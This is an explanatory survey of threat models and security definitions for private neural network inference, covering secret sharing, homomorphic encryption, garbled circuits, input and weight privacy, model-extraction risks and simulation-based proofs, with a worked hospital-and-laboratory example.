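# Threat Models and Security Definitions for Private Neural Network Inference

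## Who takes part in private inference and how it works

Private neural network inference uses cryptographic methods to run one party's data through another party's neural network without revealing the data to the party running the network. The party with the data receives the network's output. Many protocols also hide the network's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine what it computes, from the party with the data.

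Suppose a hospital wants a readmission-risk score for a patient, and a laboratory has trained a proprietary model that produces such scores. The hospital could upload the patient's file, but regulations may forbid this, as *Crypto-Nets* (Xie, Bilenko and colleagues, 2014) points out in a nearly identical opening example. The laboratory could instead send the model to the hospital, but *Gazelle* (Juvekar, Vaikuntanathan and Chandrakasan, 2018) gives two reasons why a model's owner would refuse: the owner could no longer charge for predictions, and a model trained on patient records may reveal something about those patients.

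The hospital here is the client, which holds the input and is meant to receive the output. The laboratory is both the server, which runs the model, and the model owner. Different parties can hold these two roles; for example, a laboratory might run its model on a cloud provider's machines. Some designs divide the work among two or more servers that must not combine the information they receive. The same kind of institution can also take different roles. In *Gazelle*, the hospital owns the model and outside users query it.

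Rathee, Rathee and colleagues (2020), in *CrypTFlow2*, put the goal compactly. Write F for the network's architecture, which both sides know, w for the weights and x for the input. The client should end up with F(x, w). The server should learn nothing about x, and the client should learn nothing about w beyond what it can deduce from x and F(x, w). The exception is a real one, because every answer carries some information about the weights that produced it. (Making the goal precise takes a comparison with an imaginary trusted party.)

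### What the network computes

A neural network alternates between linear and non-linear layers. A linear layer multiplies a list of numbers by a matrix of weights W and usually adds a constant to each result. A non-linear layer then applies a simple function to the results, usually to each one separately. A common choice is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero.

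Suppose the patient's file consists of two numbers, x = (3, 5), and the laboratory's first matrix has the rows (2, 1) and (1, −4). The linear layer gives 2·3 + 1·5 = 11 and 1·3 − 4·5 = −17. ReLU turns these into 11 and 0, which are the input to the next linear layer. The laboratory wants to protect the matrix, but ReLU is not secret.

A language model is a network of this general kind, run once for every token (a word or piece of a word) that it generates. *Cachemir* (Yu, Soto and colleagues, 2026) describes two stages. In the prefill stage, the model processes the whole prompt at once and stores two lists of numbers for each token, a key and a value. In the decoding stage, it processes only the newest token, compares it with the stored keys, uses the result to weight the stored values, and adds the new token's key and value to the store, called the KV cache. This comparing and weighting,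 called attention, complicates the cryptography because it multiplies private data by other private data, whereas an ordinary linear layer multiplies private data by weights the server knows.

### Splitting and encrypting numbers

The protocols work mostly with whole numbers that wrap around at a limit called the modulus. With a modulus of 100, for example, 62 + 45 gives 7. The numbers from 50 to 99 can then represent −50 to −1, so −17 is written as 83. Neural network weights are fractions, so interactive systems first scale them up to integers.

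Additive secret sharing splits a number into random-looking parts that add up to it, modulo some fixed number. With a modulus of 100, someone sharing the number 7 could draw a random number from 0 to 99, say 62, and give it to one party and 45 to the other, since 62 + 45 = 107, which is 7 modulo 100. Each share alone is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 99, whatever the secret is, so a party with only one share can't learn the secret, however much computing power it has. Rathee and colleagues typically use a modulus of 2³² instead.

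The parties can also add two shared numbers, or multiply one by a public constant, without exchanging messages. For example, if both triple their shares, they hold 86 and 35, which add up to 21 modulo 100, three times the secret. Multiplying two shared numbers is harder because (a₁ + a₂)(b₁ + b₂) contains the cross terms a₁b₂ and a₂b₁, and each party holds only one factor of each. The hospital and the laboratory face this problem from the start, since the hospital has x and the laboratory has W.

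Homomorphic encryption (HE) allows computation on encrypted data without the decryption key. In *Optimizing Privacy-Preserving Primitives to Support LLM-Scale Applications*, Jandali, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe the four algorithms of an HE scheme. The first generates keys, the second encrypts, the third decrypts, and the fourth computes a function on ciphertexts, producing an encrypted result.

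A toy version shows why this can work. Let the hospital's secret key be 37, and let all arithmetic wrap around at 10,000. To encrypt a number m, the hospital picks a random number a and a small error e, and publishes the pair (a, 37a + 100m + e). With a = 412 and e = 2, the number 3 becomes (412, 5546). With a = 158 and e = −1, the number 5 becomes (158, 6345). Without the key, the laboratory can double the first pair and add the second, which gives (982, 7437). The hospital decrypts this by subtracting 37 times the first entry from the second, which gives 1103. It rounds this to 1100 and divides by 100 to get 11, which is 2·3 + 1·5.

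Anyone could break the toy by trying keys. The schemes in use replace its single numbers with polynomials that have thousands of coefficients, but the skeleton is the same, including the error term. The error, or noise, is what makes the key hard to recover, and it grows as the computation proceeds. Above, 2 and −1 became 3. Once it reaches 50 the rounding goes wrong and the answer with it. (The 3 also depends on the laboratory's weights, and the hospital can see it, so ciphertext noise is a possible leak.)

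Like the toy scheme, an additively homomorphic scheme can only add ciphertexts and multiply them by known numbers. A fully homomorphic scheme can also multiply ciphertexts by each other. It can do so without limit because bootstrapping, a computationally intensive operation, brings the noise back down.

In the remaining tool, garbled circuits, one party writes a function as a circuit of logic gates, assigns two random keys to every wire (one for 0, one for 1), and encrypts each gate's table of results under the keys of its input wires. The other party receives one key per input wire. With these keys, it can decrypt exactly one entry in each table and reach the output without learning any intermediate value. It gets the keys for its own input bits through oblivious transfer, an exchange in which the receiver takes one of two items and the sender does not find out which (Evans, Kolesnikov and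 Rosulek, 2018, *A Pragmatic Introduction to Secure Multi-Party Computation*).

### One layer between two parties

With these tools the hospital and the laboratory can work through the first layer.

1. The hospital generates a key, encrypts x = (3, 5) and sends Enc(x).
2. The laboratory multiplies by its matrix under encryption and obtains Enc(Wx), a ciphertext of (11, 83).
3. The laboratory draws a random r = (62, 45), adds it under encryption and returns Enc(Wx + r). It keeps −r, which is (38, 55).
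4. The hospital decrypts and finds (73, 28).

Neither party now knows Wx, but they hold shares that sum to it: 73 + 38 wraps to 11, and 28 + 55 is 83, which stands for −17. This is the linear layer of *Gazelle*, with a sign error corrected (Juvekar and colleagues write the server's share as r, so the shares do not sum to Wx). *XONN* (2019) and *Jaguar* (Jeong, Jung and colleagues, 2026) use the same procedure but subtract r instead of adding it, so the step has changed little in eight years.

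The random r protects the laboratory's model. Xie and colleagues describe an older design, which Orlandi and colleagues proposed in 2007, where the server sends the encrypted input of each non-linear function to the data owner, who decrypts it, applies the function, encrypts the result and sends it back. The decrypted values leak information about the model. In the example, the hospital would see 11 and, knowing that it had put in 3 and 5, would have an equation for the two weights in the first row: 3w₁ + 5w₂ = 11. A second patient would usually supply another equation, which is enough to solve for both weights. Orlandi and colleagues added safeguards such as a random order of execution. With r, the hospital sees only 73 and 28, which it could have drawn at random itself.

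ReLU comes next. Neither party can apply it to its own share, because neither 73 nor 38 alone shows whether their sum is positive. In *Gazelle*, the two parties run a garbled circuit that adds their shares, wraps the sum, applies ReLU and splits the result into new shares using fresh randomness from the laboratory. If the laboratory's new shares are (90, 20), the hospital gets (21, 80), and the two sets add up to (11, 0) after wrapping.

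Rathee and colleagues avoid the garbled circuit. When the modulus is a power of two, a number's top bit gives its sign. That bit depends on the top bit of each share, which the share's holder can read, and on whether adding the remaining bits produces a carry. Finding the carry means determining which of two private numbers is larger, which cryptographers have studied for decades as the millionaires' problem. Rathee and colleagues solve it with oblivious transfer.

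To start the next layer, the hospital encrypts its new share and sends it to the laboratory, which adds its own share under encryption to get Enc(11, 0). The ciphertext is fresh, so it carries no noise from the first layer. The parties repeat this process for each layer. At the end, the laboratory sends its share of the result to the hospital, which adds the two shares to get its score.

Juvekar and colleagues alternate between additively homomorphic encryption and garbled circuits because each suits a different kind of layer. A linear layer with n inputs and n outputs needs n² multiplications, which would make a very large garbled circuit. An additively homomorphic scheme handles them efficiently because noise builds up over only one layer. The additive scheme cannot compute ReLU, which is not a sum of multiples of its inputs, but a garbled circuit for ReLU grows only in proportion to n.

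### Letting the server evaluate the whole network

Alternatively, the hospital can encrypt its input and send it to the laboratory, which evaluates every layer on ciphertexts and returns one encrypted score. The two exchange no data during the evaluation.

Xie and colleagues sketched this design in 2014. Adding and multiplying ciphertexts is enough to compute any polynomial whose degree the encryption scheme can handle. ReLU is not a polynomial, but it and the other usual non-linear functions are continuous, so a classical theorem of analysis guarantees that some polynomial approximates the whole network as closely as desired for inputs within a bounded range. But if each layer's non-linear function is replaced by a polynomial of degree d, a network with l layers becomes a polynomial of degree dˡ, which is 1,024 for ten layers even with plain squaring. Multiplying ciphertexts also adds far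 more noise than adding them does. Xie and colleagues therefore recommended shallow networks and low-degree approximations.

*CryptoNets* (Gilad-Bachrach, Dowlin and colleagues, 2016) turned the idea into a working system that classified encrypted images of handwritten digits with 99% accuracy. The cloud service held no decryption key and learned neither the image nor its own prediction. Juvekar and colleagues noted that the network had to use squaring instead of the usual ReLU, so its developers had to retrain it.

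Ten years later, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) apply the same design to a language model in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation...*. They evaluate all 32 layers of Llama 3 8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, on an encrypted prompt of 128 tokens. The client splits its prompt into tokens, looks up the list of numbers that represents each one, encrypts these lists and waits for the result. The encryption scheme, CKKS, works with approximate real numbers. Bootstrapping limits the noise, and polynomials, some of them inside iterative formulas, approximate the non-linear functions. Fan and colleagues fit each polynomial to the range of values they observed on sample text, and they add a safety margin because other prompts may produce values outside that range.

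In the interactive design, the client must stay online and exchange messages with the server at every non-linear layer, but ReLU is computed exactly. In the other design, the client sends one message and receives one, the server does nearly all the computation, and the non-linear functions are approximated. For text generation, the server must also keep the KV cache encrypted and extend it with every token, the problem Yu and colleagues set out to solve.

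### Parties that follow the protocol and parties that do not

So far we have assumed that both parties follow the protocol. A semi-honest party follows it but analyses everything it sees to try to learn more. A malicious party may deviate from the protocol in any way.

Work on private inference usually assumes a semi-honest attacker, which only reads its own messages. Juvekar and colleagues, Rathee and colleagues, Yu and colleagues, and Jeong and colleagues assume this of both client and server. Fan and colleagues assume it only of the server. They treat the weights as public, so their client has nothing to steal. Evans and colleagues defend the model, which can look too weak to be worth a proof, partly by pointing out that a participant who acts honestly today cannot rule out that someone will later break into its stored records.

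The example shows how much depends on the assumption. After the first ReLU, the hospital holds the shares 21 and 80, which the protocol requires it to encrypt and send back. Suppose it encrypts 26 instead of 21. The laboratory adds its 90, gets a ciphertext of 16 instead of 11, and computes the second layer on the wrong value. It cannot detect the error because it has only the ciphertext.

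## Protecting the client's input and protecting the model's weights

The hospital wants to keep the patient's file and the score secret, and it wants the score to be correct. The laboratory wants to keep its weights secret. A protocol can meet one party's requirements and none of the other's, so calling it "private inference" doesn't specify whose secrets it protects or from whom.

### Who must not learn what

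Input privacy means that the server learns nothing about the client's input x. *Slalom* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2018) states this as a test. A protocol passes if, for any two inputs of the same size, such as (3, 5) and (4, 9), no feasible computation on what the server saw can tell a run on one from a run on the other.

Output privacy means that only the party entitled to the result learns it. A server that passes the test above can't learn the score either, because knowing it would let the server distinguish two patients with different scores. Sometimes, though, the server is supposed to learn the result. *Partially Encrypted Machine Learning using Functional Encryption* (Ryffel, Dufour-Sans and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a mail server that has to act on a spam verdict while the recipient is offline. In functional encryption, the recipient gives the server a key that decrypts only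 one chosen function of the message.

The test then has to change because the server can always tell spam from other mail. Ryffel and colleagues compare only inputs with the same intended result and ask what else the server can find out about them. This matters because their scheme handles only quadratic functions, so the server sees the decrypted values of a layer before the final output. In their experiment, the inputs were images of digits in two fonts, and the server was meant to learn the digit but not the font. They trained the network to defeat an adversary guessing the font, and it still classified over 97.7% of the digits correctly.

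The result can also belong to a third party. *Dash* (Sander, Berndt and colleagues, 2023) separates the role of "result owner" from that of "input owner". When different parties hold these roles, even the party that supplied the data must not learn the result. *SecDTD* (2026) points out that the computation is useless unless someone learns the result.

Intermediate values, the numbers passed between layers, need protection from both parties. Hiding them from the server is part of input privacy. Hiding them from the client protects the weights. In the earlier example, a hospital that sees the 11 gets an equation for two of the weights. Some recent protocols for transformers, the networks behind language models, show the client these values in shuffled order so that the non-linear functions can be computed in plaintext, which makes inference tens of times faster. *On the (In-)Security of the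 Shuffling Defense in the Transformer Secure Inference* (2026) presents an attack that realigns the shuffled values and then solves a linear system for the weights. In tests on two small language models, Pythia-70m and GPT-2, the attack recovered weights close to the originals.

Model weights may need to be hidden from the server or from the client. If the client owns the model, the server must not learn it, and Tramèr and Boneh can reuse their test: the server should be unable to tell when one model is swapped for another. The test fails when the weights must be hidden from the client, as the laboratory needs, because two different models generally give the client different scores. Rathee and colleagues therefore require that the client learn nothing about the model except what it can deduce from its own input and output. *SecMoE* (2026) also makes an exception for public facts, including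 the number of layers, each layer's size and type, and the activation functions.

Integrity means that the client doesn't accept a wrong result. Tramèr and Boneh require the probability that it does to stay below some bound t, whatever the server does. Integrity is separate from secrecy, but weight privacy is of little use without something like it, because a server that returns random numbers reveals nothing about its weights. Tramèr and Boneh therefore want the server to commit to one model first, for instance by publishing a fingerprint of the weights, and to convince each client that it used that model.

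### Systems that promise different subsets

Hiding intermediate values follows from the other secrecy goals, but a system can meet some of those other goals without meeting the rest. The table lists the guarantees of six systems. Tramèr and Boneh use SafetyNets, a 2017 system for checking a cloud's computation, as a comparison. In *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026), the provider attaches a zero-knowledge proof to each answer. The proof convinces the client that the committed model produced the answer, but does not reveal the weights.

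| System | Input hidden from server | Output hidden from server | Weights hidden from client | Wrong results detectable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyNets | no | no | no | yes |
| Wang | no | no | yes | yes |
| Ryffel and colleagues | yes, apart from the result | no | no | no |
| Fan and colleagues | yes | yes | no | no |
| Juvekar and colleagues | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Sander and colleagues | yes | yes | no | yes |

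Wang's system and the encrypted Llama 3 8B from Fan and colleagues share no security guarantees. In Wang's system, the provider reads every prompt, as an ordinary chatbot provider does.

### Hiding only the prompt

In the threat model that Fan and colleagues published in September 2026, a semi-honest server can study the encrypted input, the intermediate ciphertexts, the keys that let it compute on ciphertexts, and all public information. The server must not learn the prompt or any value derived from it. They treat the weights, the architecture, the sequence length, the cryptographic parameters and the running time as public. They exclude servers that deviate from the protocol, side channels (such as a processor's power use), access patterns and denial of service.

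Public weights are a natural choice for Llama 3 8B, which anyone can download. They also simplify the protocol, because the client can look up its tokens in its own copy of the embedding table. A provider with secret weights would have to give the client that table or find a way to do the lookup under encryption. But the encrypted evaluation takes 366 seconds for 128 tokens on an Nvidia H100, and a client with a good laptop could run the same model locally in far less time. The design becomes attractive for models too large for the client's own hardware.

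A protocol can keep the model's weights on the server without guaranteeing that they stay private. In *FHEON* (Njungle, Jahns and Kinsy, 2025), the server computes on ciphertexts with proprietary weights that it never sends to the client. The paper claims to protect only the client's data, however, and doesn't discuss what the returned ciphertexts might reveal. *ENSI* (2025), which also uses homomorphic encryption, but for language models, claims to protect both the client's data and the model's weights.

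### Hiding the weights as well

Interactive protocols usually promise to protect both the client's input and the model's weights. Diaa, Fenaux and colleagues (2023), in *Fast and Private Inference of Deep Neural Networks by Co-designing Activation Functions*, write this as f(image, model) = (label, ∅), meaning the client gets a label and the server gets nothing. Two protocols from September 2026, *OptiPrime* (2026) and *DegreeSpar* (2026), also keep the input and weights private and treat the architecture as public. Diaa and colleagues also make the mean and standard deviation of the training set public, which discloses a little about the training data.

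Sander and colleagues do not try to keep the model's weights private. Attackers can reconstruct models from their input-output behaviour, among other sources, which makes model privacy "an impossible goal for many scenarios". Leaving the weights public also reduces the computation needed for the linear layers. Dash runs the whole network as a garbled circuit over numbers larger than single bits, and multiplying by a known constant, such as a public weight, needs no extra ciphertexts in such a circuit.

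Nobody in this literature disputes that outputs leak. Xia, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *CRYPTPEFT*, call this exposure unavoidable and promise only that the client gains nothing beyond it. So Sander and colleagues have a good argument against telling a model owner "nobody can copy your model". It's a much weaker argument against promising that the protocol won't make copying easier. An owner can charge for queries and limit their number, but can do nothing about weights that have already leaked. (Input privacy does take away one defence, because the server can count queries but not read them.)

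*Gecko* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also gives some evidence of how much protection the narrower promise gives. In its experiment, an attacker trained a copy of an image classifier on 5,000 of the classifier's answers. Exposing all of the model except some neurons in the first two layers raised the copy's accuracy by 43 to 44 percentage points compared with full protection, although the exposed part was not usable by itself.

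Model owners want to protect their weights for the two reasons Juvekar and colleagues gave, lost income and exposed training data. *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (2026) argues that the operations in a language model are largely standard and often public, so the provider's intellectual property is mainly in the learned weights.

A client with the weights can search them offline for details of the training data, for as long as it likes and with access to every intermediate value. A client with only outputs has less information, but the outputs can still reveal something about the training data. Diaa and colleagues treat protecting that data as a separate problem. They advise owners to round the outputs or to train with differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can influence the model.

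### Open weights

When anyone can download the model, it is pointless to hide its weights from the client, or to hide intermediate values that the client could compute itself. The goals that protect the client still apply in full. Output privacy becomes more important because a server that saw the output could run the public model on guessed prompts until one produced the same answer.

Integrity matters too. Wang lists ways a provider can cheat, such as substituting a cheaper model, reducing the precision of the weights without notice, or returning stored answers. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) describes a proof system for DeepSeek-V3. The proofs also hide the model's parameters, which is of no use here because its weights are already public, but they are still useful for assuring the client that the right model ran.

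### A public base with a private part

Many services take a public model, called the backbone, and train a small addition to it for their own task. Only the addition is secret, so the client can run the backbone unencrypted on its own machine and use cryptography only for the rest.

Xia and colleagues found that standard adapters break weight privacy when the client runs the backbone. These adapters are additions inside the backbone's layers that feed their results back into it. The client must decrypt those results, so it learns both the private adapter's inputs and its outputs. CryptPEFT lets data flow only from the backbone to the adapter, and the client decrypts nothing until the final prediction.

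The restriction reduces accuracy with ordinary adapters. For one common type, it fell from 97.3% to 95.8% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, and from 91.8% to 63.2% on photographs of house numbers. Xia and colleagues redesigned the adapter to recover much of the loss. Their system reaches 85.5% accuracy on the harder CIFAR-100 and takes 2.26 seconds per inference.

Wei and colleagues raise a subtler problem, which arises when the client sends only the features from the backbone's last layer. These features are a condensed description of the image, and learning how the private part maps them to labels may be easier than learning the whole task from raw images. The protocol can still satisfy its security definition, since the client sees only outputs, but the secret function is now smaller and simpler, and its outputs reveal more of it.

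Gecko therefore collects features from around 50 layers of the backbone and uses fixed random projections to compress them, into about 104,000 numbers in one version. With a similar number of features and 200 to 5,000 queries, copies of a last-layer design were 19 to 27 percentage points more accurate than copies of Gecko. In another test, on photographs in 101 categories, a copy of Gecko made with 6,400 queries was 85.7% accurate, compared with 93.1% for a copy of a conventional model with the same type of backbone. Gecko itself was 95.5% accurate. Wei and colleagues aim to move the backbone to the client without adding to the risk that ordinary queries already create. Their evidence for this comes from experiments on particular attacks, and they don't present 85.7% as safe.

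Those experiments used far fewer queries than a client would need to recover the private weights with simple algebra. In Gecko's fastest version, the private part is a single linear layer, and the client knows the layer's inputs because it computes them itself. Each answer therefore gives the client one linear equation per category. With roughly 104,000 sufficiently varied queries, it could solve for everything in the layer that affects the predictions, up to rounding error, while following the protocol. The protocol still provides some weight privacy, but only for the private part, and a client can recover a small private part quickly.

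The private weights can also belong to the client. In *Privacy from Symmetry* (2026), the client fine-tunes a public model, disguises the main weights with secret rotations and uploads them to the server. It keeps the first and last stages of the model on its own machine. Here the weights need protection from the server, and nothing has to be hidden from the client.

### A client that already has a near copy

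A client might already hold last year's version of the laboratory's model, or a rival's version built on the same base. The definition of weight privacy still applies, but it only limits what the protocol adds to the client's knowledge. Only the difference between the two models remains secret, and it may be tiny. Replacing a full 4,096-by-4,096 matrix takes almost 17 million numbers. Low-rank adaptation, a common fine-tuning method, instead adds the product of two thin matrices, which together contain 65,536 numbers if their width is 8. The client needs far fewer outputs to determine these. The client can therefore recover the complete model even if the protocol meets its definition perfectly.

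Input privacy and output privacy are unaffected. The client can also use the near copy as a rough integrity check by comparing its answers with the server's. This would expose a server that had switched to a much worse model, but not one that had made small changes.

### Weights that contain personal data

The laboratory's model may have memorised parts of the patient records it was trained on. Those patients take no part in the protocol and are not mentioned in its goals. Weight privacy helps them indirectly, because it blocks the most direct way to extract their data. However, it does not restrict the model's outputs, even one that repeats a patient's record word for word. If the laboratory rents a cloud server, the patients also need the weights hidden from the cloud, which a protocol that protects weights only from clients does not provide. If the laboratory publishes the model, weight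 privacy cannot help them, and any protection has to come from how the model was trained.

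## How security is defined by comparison with a trusted party

The swapping test for input privacy does not work for weights, since a different model usually gives the hospital a different score. Cryptographers instead compare the protocol with an imaginary arrangement in which the hospital and the laboratory each give their secret to someone they both trust, who computes the score, gives it to the hospital and forgets the rest. A protocol is secure if neither side learns more from it than from this arrangement.

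Whatever the score itself reveals about the weights, the trusted party would have revealed it too, so nobody holds that against the protocol.

### The ideal functionality

Cryptographers call the imaginary trusted party the ideal functionality and describe it by what it takes in and gives out. If f_W(x) is the output of a network with weights W on the input x, the functionality for private inference is

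F(x, W) = (f_W(x), ⊥)

The first entry goes to the client and the second to the server, and ⊥ means "nothing". The choice of f determines what the client learns. If f returns a probability for each of a thousand diagnoses, the hospital is entitled to all thousand numbers, and even a perfectly secure protocol will deliver them. A model owner who wants to reveal only the most likely diagnosis has to define f to return only that.

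### Views and simulators

A party's view of a real run consists of its input, its random choices and the messages it received. In the one-layer protocol, the laboratory's view is its matrix, its mask (62, 45) and the two ciphertexts from the hospital, (412, 5546) and (158, 6345). The hospital's view is its input (3, 5), its key, the random numbers it used to encrypt, and the ciphertexts the laboratory sent back.

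A simulator is an algorithm that receives only the party's input and output, which is all the party would have after dealing with the trusted party, and must produce a fake view. If the fake view can't be distinguished from a real one, the messages reveal nothing beyond that input and output, because anything the laboratory could work out from a real view it could also work out from a fake one it had made itself. The simulator is used only in the proof and is not run when the system is in use.

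"As good as" means computationally indistinguishable. A distinguisher D is any efficient algorithm that looks at a view and outputs 0 or 1. *Invoking Semi-Honest 2PC Simulators* allows the probability that D outputs 1 to differ between the two kinds of view by at most μ(λ). The security parameter λ governs the size of the keys, and μ is negligible, meaning that as λ grows it eventually becomes smaller than 1/λ, 1/λ² or any other such power. The definition covers only efficient algorithms because a laboratory with unlimited time could try every key and read the input.

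Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2022), in *Joint Linear and Nonlinear Computation across Functions*, write the semi-honest definition for private inference with one simulator per party. Lightly simplified, it requires efficient algorithms Sim_C and Sim_S such that, for all x and W,

(Sim_C(x, f_W(x)), F(x, W)) ≈ (view_C(x, W), output(x, W))

(Sim_S(W), F(x, W)) ≈ (view_S(x, W), output(x, W))

where ≈ means "computationally indistinguishable" and output(x, W) is what both parties end up with in the real run. The server's simulator gets only W, because the server has no output.

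The outputs appear on both sides of the comparison because they matter when the functionality makes random choices. Suppose the trusted party flips a coin and tells only the hospital the result. In a flawed protocol, the laboratory flips the coin and sends the result to the hospital. A simulator for the laboratory can flip its own coin, and the simulated view by itself is indistinguishable from a real one. But when the view is paired with the hospital's output, the difference shows, because the two coins agree only half the time, whereas in the real protocol they always agree.

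(The definition for malicious parties is harder to meet, since the simulator must also work out which input a cheating party has in effect supplied.)

### The leakage function

The laboratory's simulator can fake the two ciphertexts only if it is given their number. Every real protocol reveals facts of this kind. A careful definition includes them in a leakage function L and adds its output to the simulators' inputs, so the simulators become Sim_C(x, f_W(x), L_C(x, W)) and Sim_S(W, L_S(x, W)). In the running example, L contains the matrix dimensions, the modulus and the encryption scheme's parameters.

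The more information L lists, the weaker the theorem. For example, if L_C(x, W) includes W itself, a protocol in which the laboratory sends its weights to the hospital is provably secure. Reading L first therefore helps in judging what the theorem guarantees.

Phrases such as "learns nothing but the output" omit L. Zhang and colleagues write in their introduction that the client should learn nothing about the model's parameters beyond what the output reveals, and their formula gives the client's simulator only x and the output. In their system description, they add that the client also learns the number, types and dimensions of the network's functions. The two statements are compatible if the architecture is public, but the formula doesn't specify that it is.

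Rathee and colleagues make a similar promise, but their implementation notes contain an exception. The software tunes the bitwidth and scale of its whole-number arithmetic on sample data, and both settings leak information about the weights, as they did in earlier systems. One of their image classifiers, ResNet50, needs 37-bit numbers, while two others need 32. A client that sees the number 37 learns something about the weights, though probably very little.

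### A proof for one layer

The one-layer protocol leaves each party with a random share of the layer's result rather than the result itself. Its functionality therefore takes x and W, splits Wx into fresh random shares and gives one to each party. The hospital receives (73, 28) and the laboratory receives (38, 55).

The laboratory's simulator is given W and the share (38, 55), so it can recover the mask (62, 45). It is not given x. It generates its own key, encrypts zero twice, and outputs the two ciphertexts as the hospital's message.

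If an efficient distinguisher could tell this simulated view from a real one, an attacker could use it to break the encryption. The attacker would choose the messages (3, 5) and (0, 0), have a key holder secretly pick one pair and encrypt it, add W and the mask, and run the distinguisher on the result to guess which pair was encrypted. IND-CPA, the standard requirement on encryption schemes, rules this out because it demands that no efficient attacker can tell encryptions of two chosen messages apart. This completes the laboratory's half of the proof.

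The hospital's simulator has x and the share (73, 28). It encrypts the share and presents the result as the laboratory's reply. Because the functionality drew the share at random, the numbers inside the fake ciphertexts have exactly the same distribution as those in a real reply.

The ciphertexts themselves can reveal the weights. In the toy scheme, the hospital chose the random numbers 412 and 158, and the first ciphertext comes back with 982 as its first entry. Adding the mask changes only the second entry. Since 2·412 + 158 = 982, and no other pair of single-digit weights produces 982, the hospital learns that the first row of the secret matrix is (2, 1). A fresh encryption of a random value does not show this pattern, so the simulation fails. The proof works only if the laboratory modifies the ciphertexts so that they reveal nothing about W except the value they encrypt, a property called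 circuit privacy.

Zhang and colleagues follow the same pattern for a larger protocol, which combines ReLU with the linear layer after it. Their client simulator replaces the ciphertexts that the server prepared in advance with encryptions of all zeros and all ones, and replaces the client's share of the sign test with random bits. It then encrypts random vectors that add up to the client's share of the result. They justify this last replacement on the grounds that the encrypted values are random. That argument accounts for the encrypted values, but a full proof also has to account for the ciphertexts themselves.

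### From one layer to a network

Zhang and colleagues start from the real view and replace one kind of message at a time with simulated ones, arguing at each step that nobody can notice the change. The intermediate mixtures of real and simulated messages are called hybrids.

The same method works for a whole network. If the protocol has J parts, let H_j be the run in which the first j parts are simulated and the rest are real. H_0 is the real protocol, and H_J is fully simulated. A distinguisher's advantage between H_0 and H_J is at most the sum of its advantages between each H_j and the next. If there are a thousand parts and each of these advantages is at most 2⁻⁴⁰, the total is below 2⁻³⁰.

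Designers rarely write out all these steps, because a general theorem covers them. Canetti (2000), in *Security and Composition of Multiparty Cryptographic Protocols*, proved that security is preserved when protocols are built from smaller ones in a natural way. The designer first writes the large protocol as if a trusted party carried out each subtask, proves it secure in that setting, and then replaces each trusted party with a secure protocol. Cryptographers call the intermediate setting the hybrid model, which gives the word "hybrid" a second meaning.

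Rathee and colleagues use the theorem in this way. Each layer in their system starts with shares of its input and ends with shares of its output, so they can combine layers in any sequence and derive the security of the whole sequence from the security of each layer.

The shares are essential because they hide the intermediate values from the client. In the older design by Orlandi and colleagues, the client decrypts those values. One could write a functionality for each layer that gives the hospital the intermediate value, such as the number 11, and prove the layer secure for it. The composition theorem would still apply and yield a correct proof, but for a network whose trusted party reveals every intermediate value to the client.

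Canetti's theorem covers subprotocols that run one after another, but a provider with many clients runs many sessions at the same time, alongside payment systems, logins and other software. *A unified framework for analyzing security of protocols* (Canetti, 2000) defines security that also holds when any other protocols run concurrently. The framework is now known by the name used in the title of a later version, *Universally Composable Security* (Canetti, 2013).

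The main change is a stronger distinguisher, called the environment. It chooses the parties' inputs, sees their outputs and exchanges messages with the adversary while the protocol runs, so it can represent everything else happening on the network. The simulator must respond convincingly during the run and cannot rewind the environment to try again. Rathee and colleagues include an environment in their definition, although they need only the sequential theorem to join the layers. The extra requirement is usually modest for semi-honest parties, since simulators like the two for the one-layer protocol never rewind.

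### A functionality that includes the approximations

Two definitions from 2026 show how much detail a precise statement needs. *FESC* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) runs private inference on long documents with Mamba-2, a model that carries a running summary from token to token instead of comparing every pair of tokens. The server computes the linear steps on CKKS ciphertexts, and the two parties compute most of the non-linear steps on shares. A 2,048-token document takes 77.3 minutes on one A100 GPU.

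The functionality takes the input x, the weights θ and public metadata μ, and returns f_θ^dep(x) to the client and nothing to the server. Here "dep" stands for "deployed", because f_θ^dep is the function the system actually computes, with its polynomial approximations and fixed-point numbers, and not the original Mamba-2. The approximation of one activation function, for example, is off by up to 0.072. If the trusted party returned the exact model's answer, a distinguisher could tell the real run from the ideal one by comparing outputs, and the security theorem would be false.

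This repair makes the errors part of the output the client is entitled to, whatever they may reveal about the weights. The theorem would also hold for a system that gave useless answers, so Zhu and colleagues treat numerical error separately from privacy and measure accuracy by experiment.

The metadata μ covers the architecture, all array shapes, the sequence length, the CKKS parameters, the polynomial degrees, the number of loop iterations and the fixed order of operations. The protocol may leak only μ, the size of every message, whether it aborted, and the timing that follows from the public schedule.

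One normalisation step picks a starting value from eight buckets, and the right bucket depends on private data. If the program stopped searching once it found the bucket, it would reveal which one it was. So in FESC, the parties always run the same seven comparisons and keep the results in shares.

The bucket boundaries and polynomial coefficients are public. Zhu and colleagues set the boundaries once, from the range of variances, so the boundaries may reveal a little about the size of the values inside the model, much like the bitwidth that Rathee and colleagues mention.

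The argument for the client's side relies on fresh random masks, as in the one-layer protocol. But the client also holds the ciphertext that contained each masked number, so the theorem assumes that the conversion from ciphertexts to shares, which the system takes from earlier work, is secure.

### Leakage functions for a single operation

*FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) defines security for one small operation at a time, such as a single ReLU. A client splits its input between two servers, which must not collude. The weights are public by default, so the definition mainly protects the input and the values computed from it.

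The system relies on function secret sharing, which splits a function instead of a number. Each server gets a key, evaluates it on a number that both can see, and obtains a share of the result. One key alone reveals nothing about the function except its size. To use this on a secret x, the servers publish x̂ = x + r, where r is a random mask that neither knows.

Ma and colleagues define two leakage functions. L_online contains the published x̂ and any masked outputs. Listing x̂ matters because a masked number is itself random only if its mask is random and fresh. If the mask 62 is used twice with modulus 100, the secrets 11 and −17 become 73 and 45. Anyone who sees both can subtract them and learn that the secrets differ by 28. Ma and colleagues therefore draw a separate mask for every number in the network.

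The other function, L_shape, contains the number and bit-widths of the comparisons, the number of intervals in a lookup table, the number of values stored for each interval, and how many times the servers run standard steps such as multiplication. These must depend only on the type of operation, but a careless design would make them depend on the mask too.

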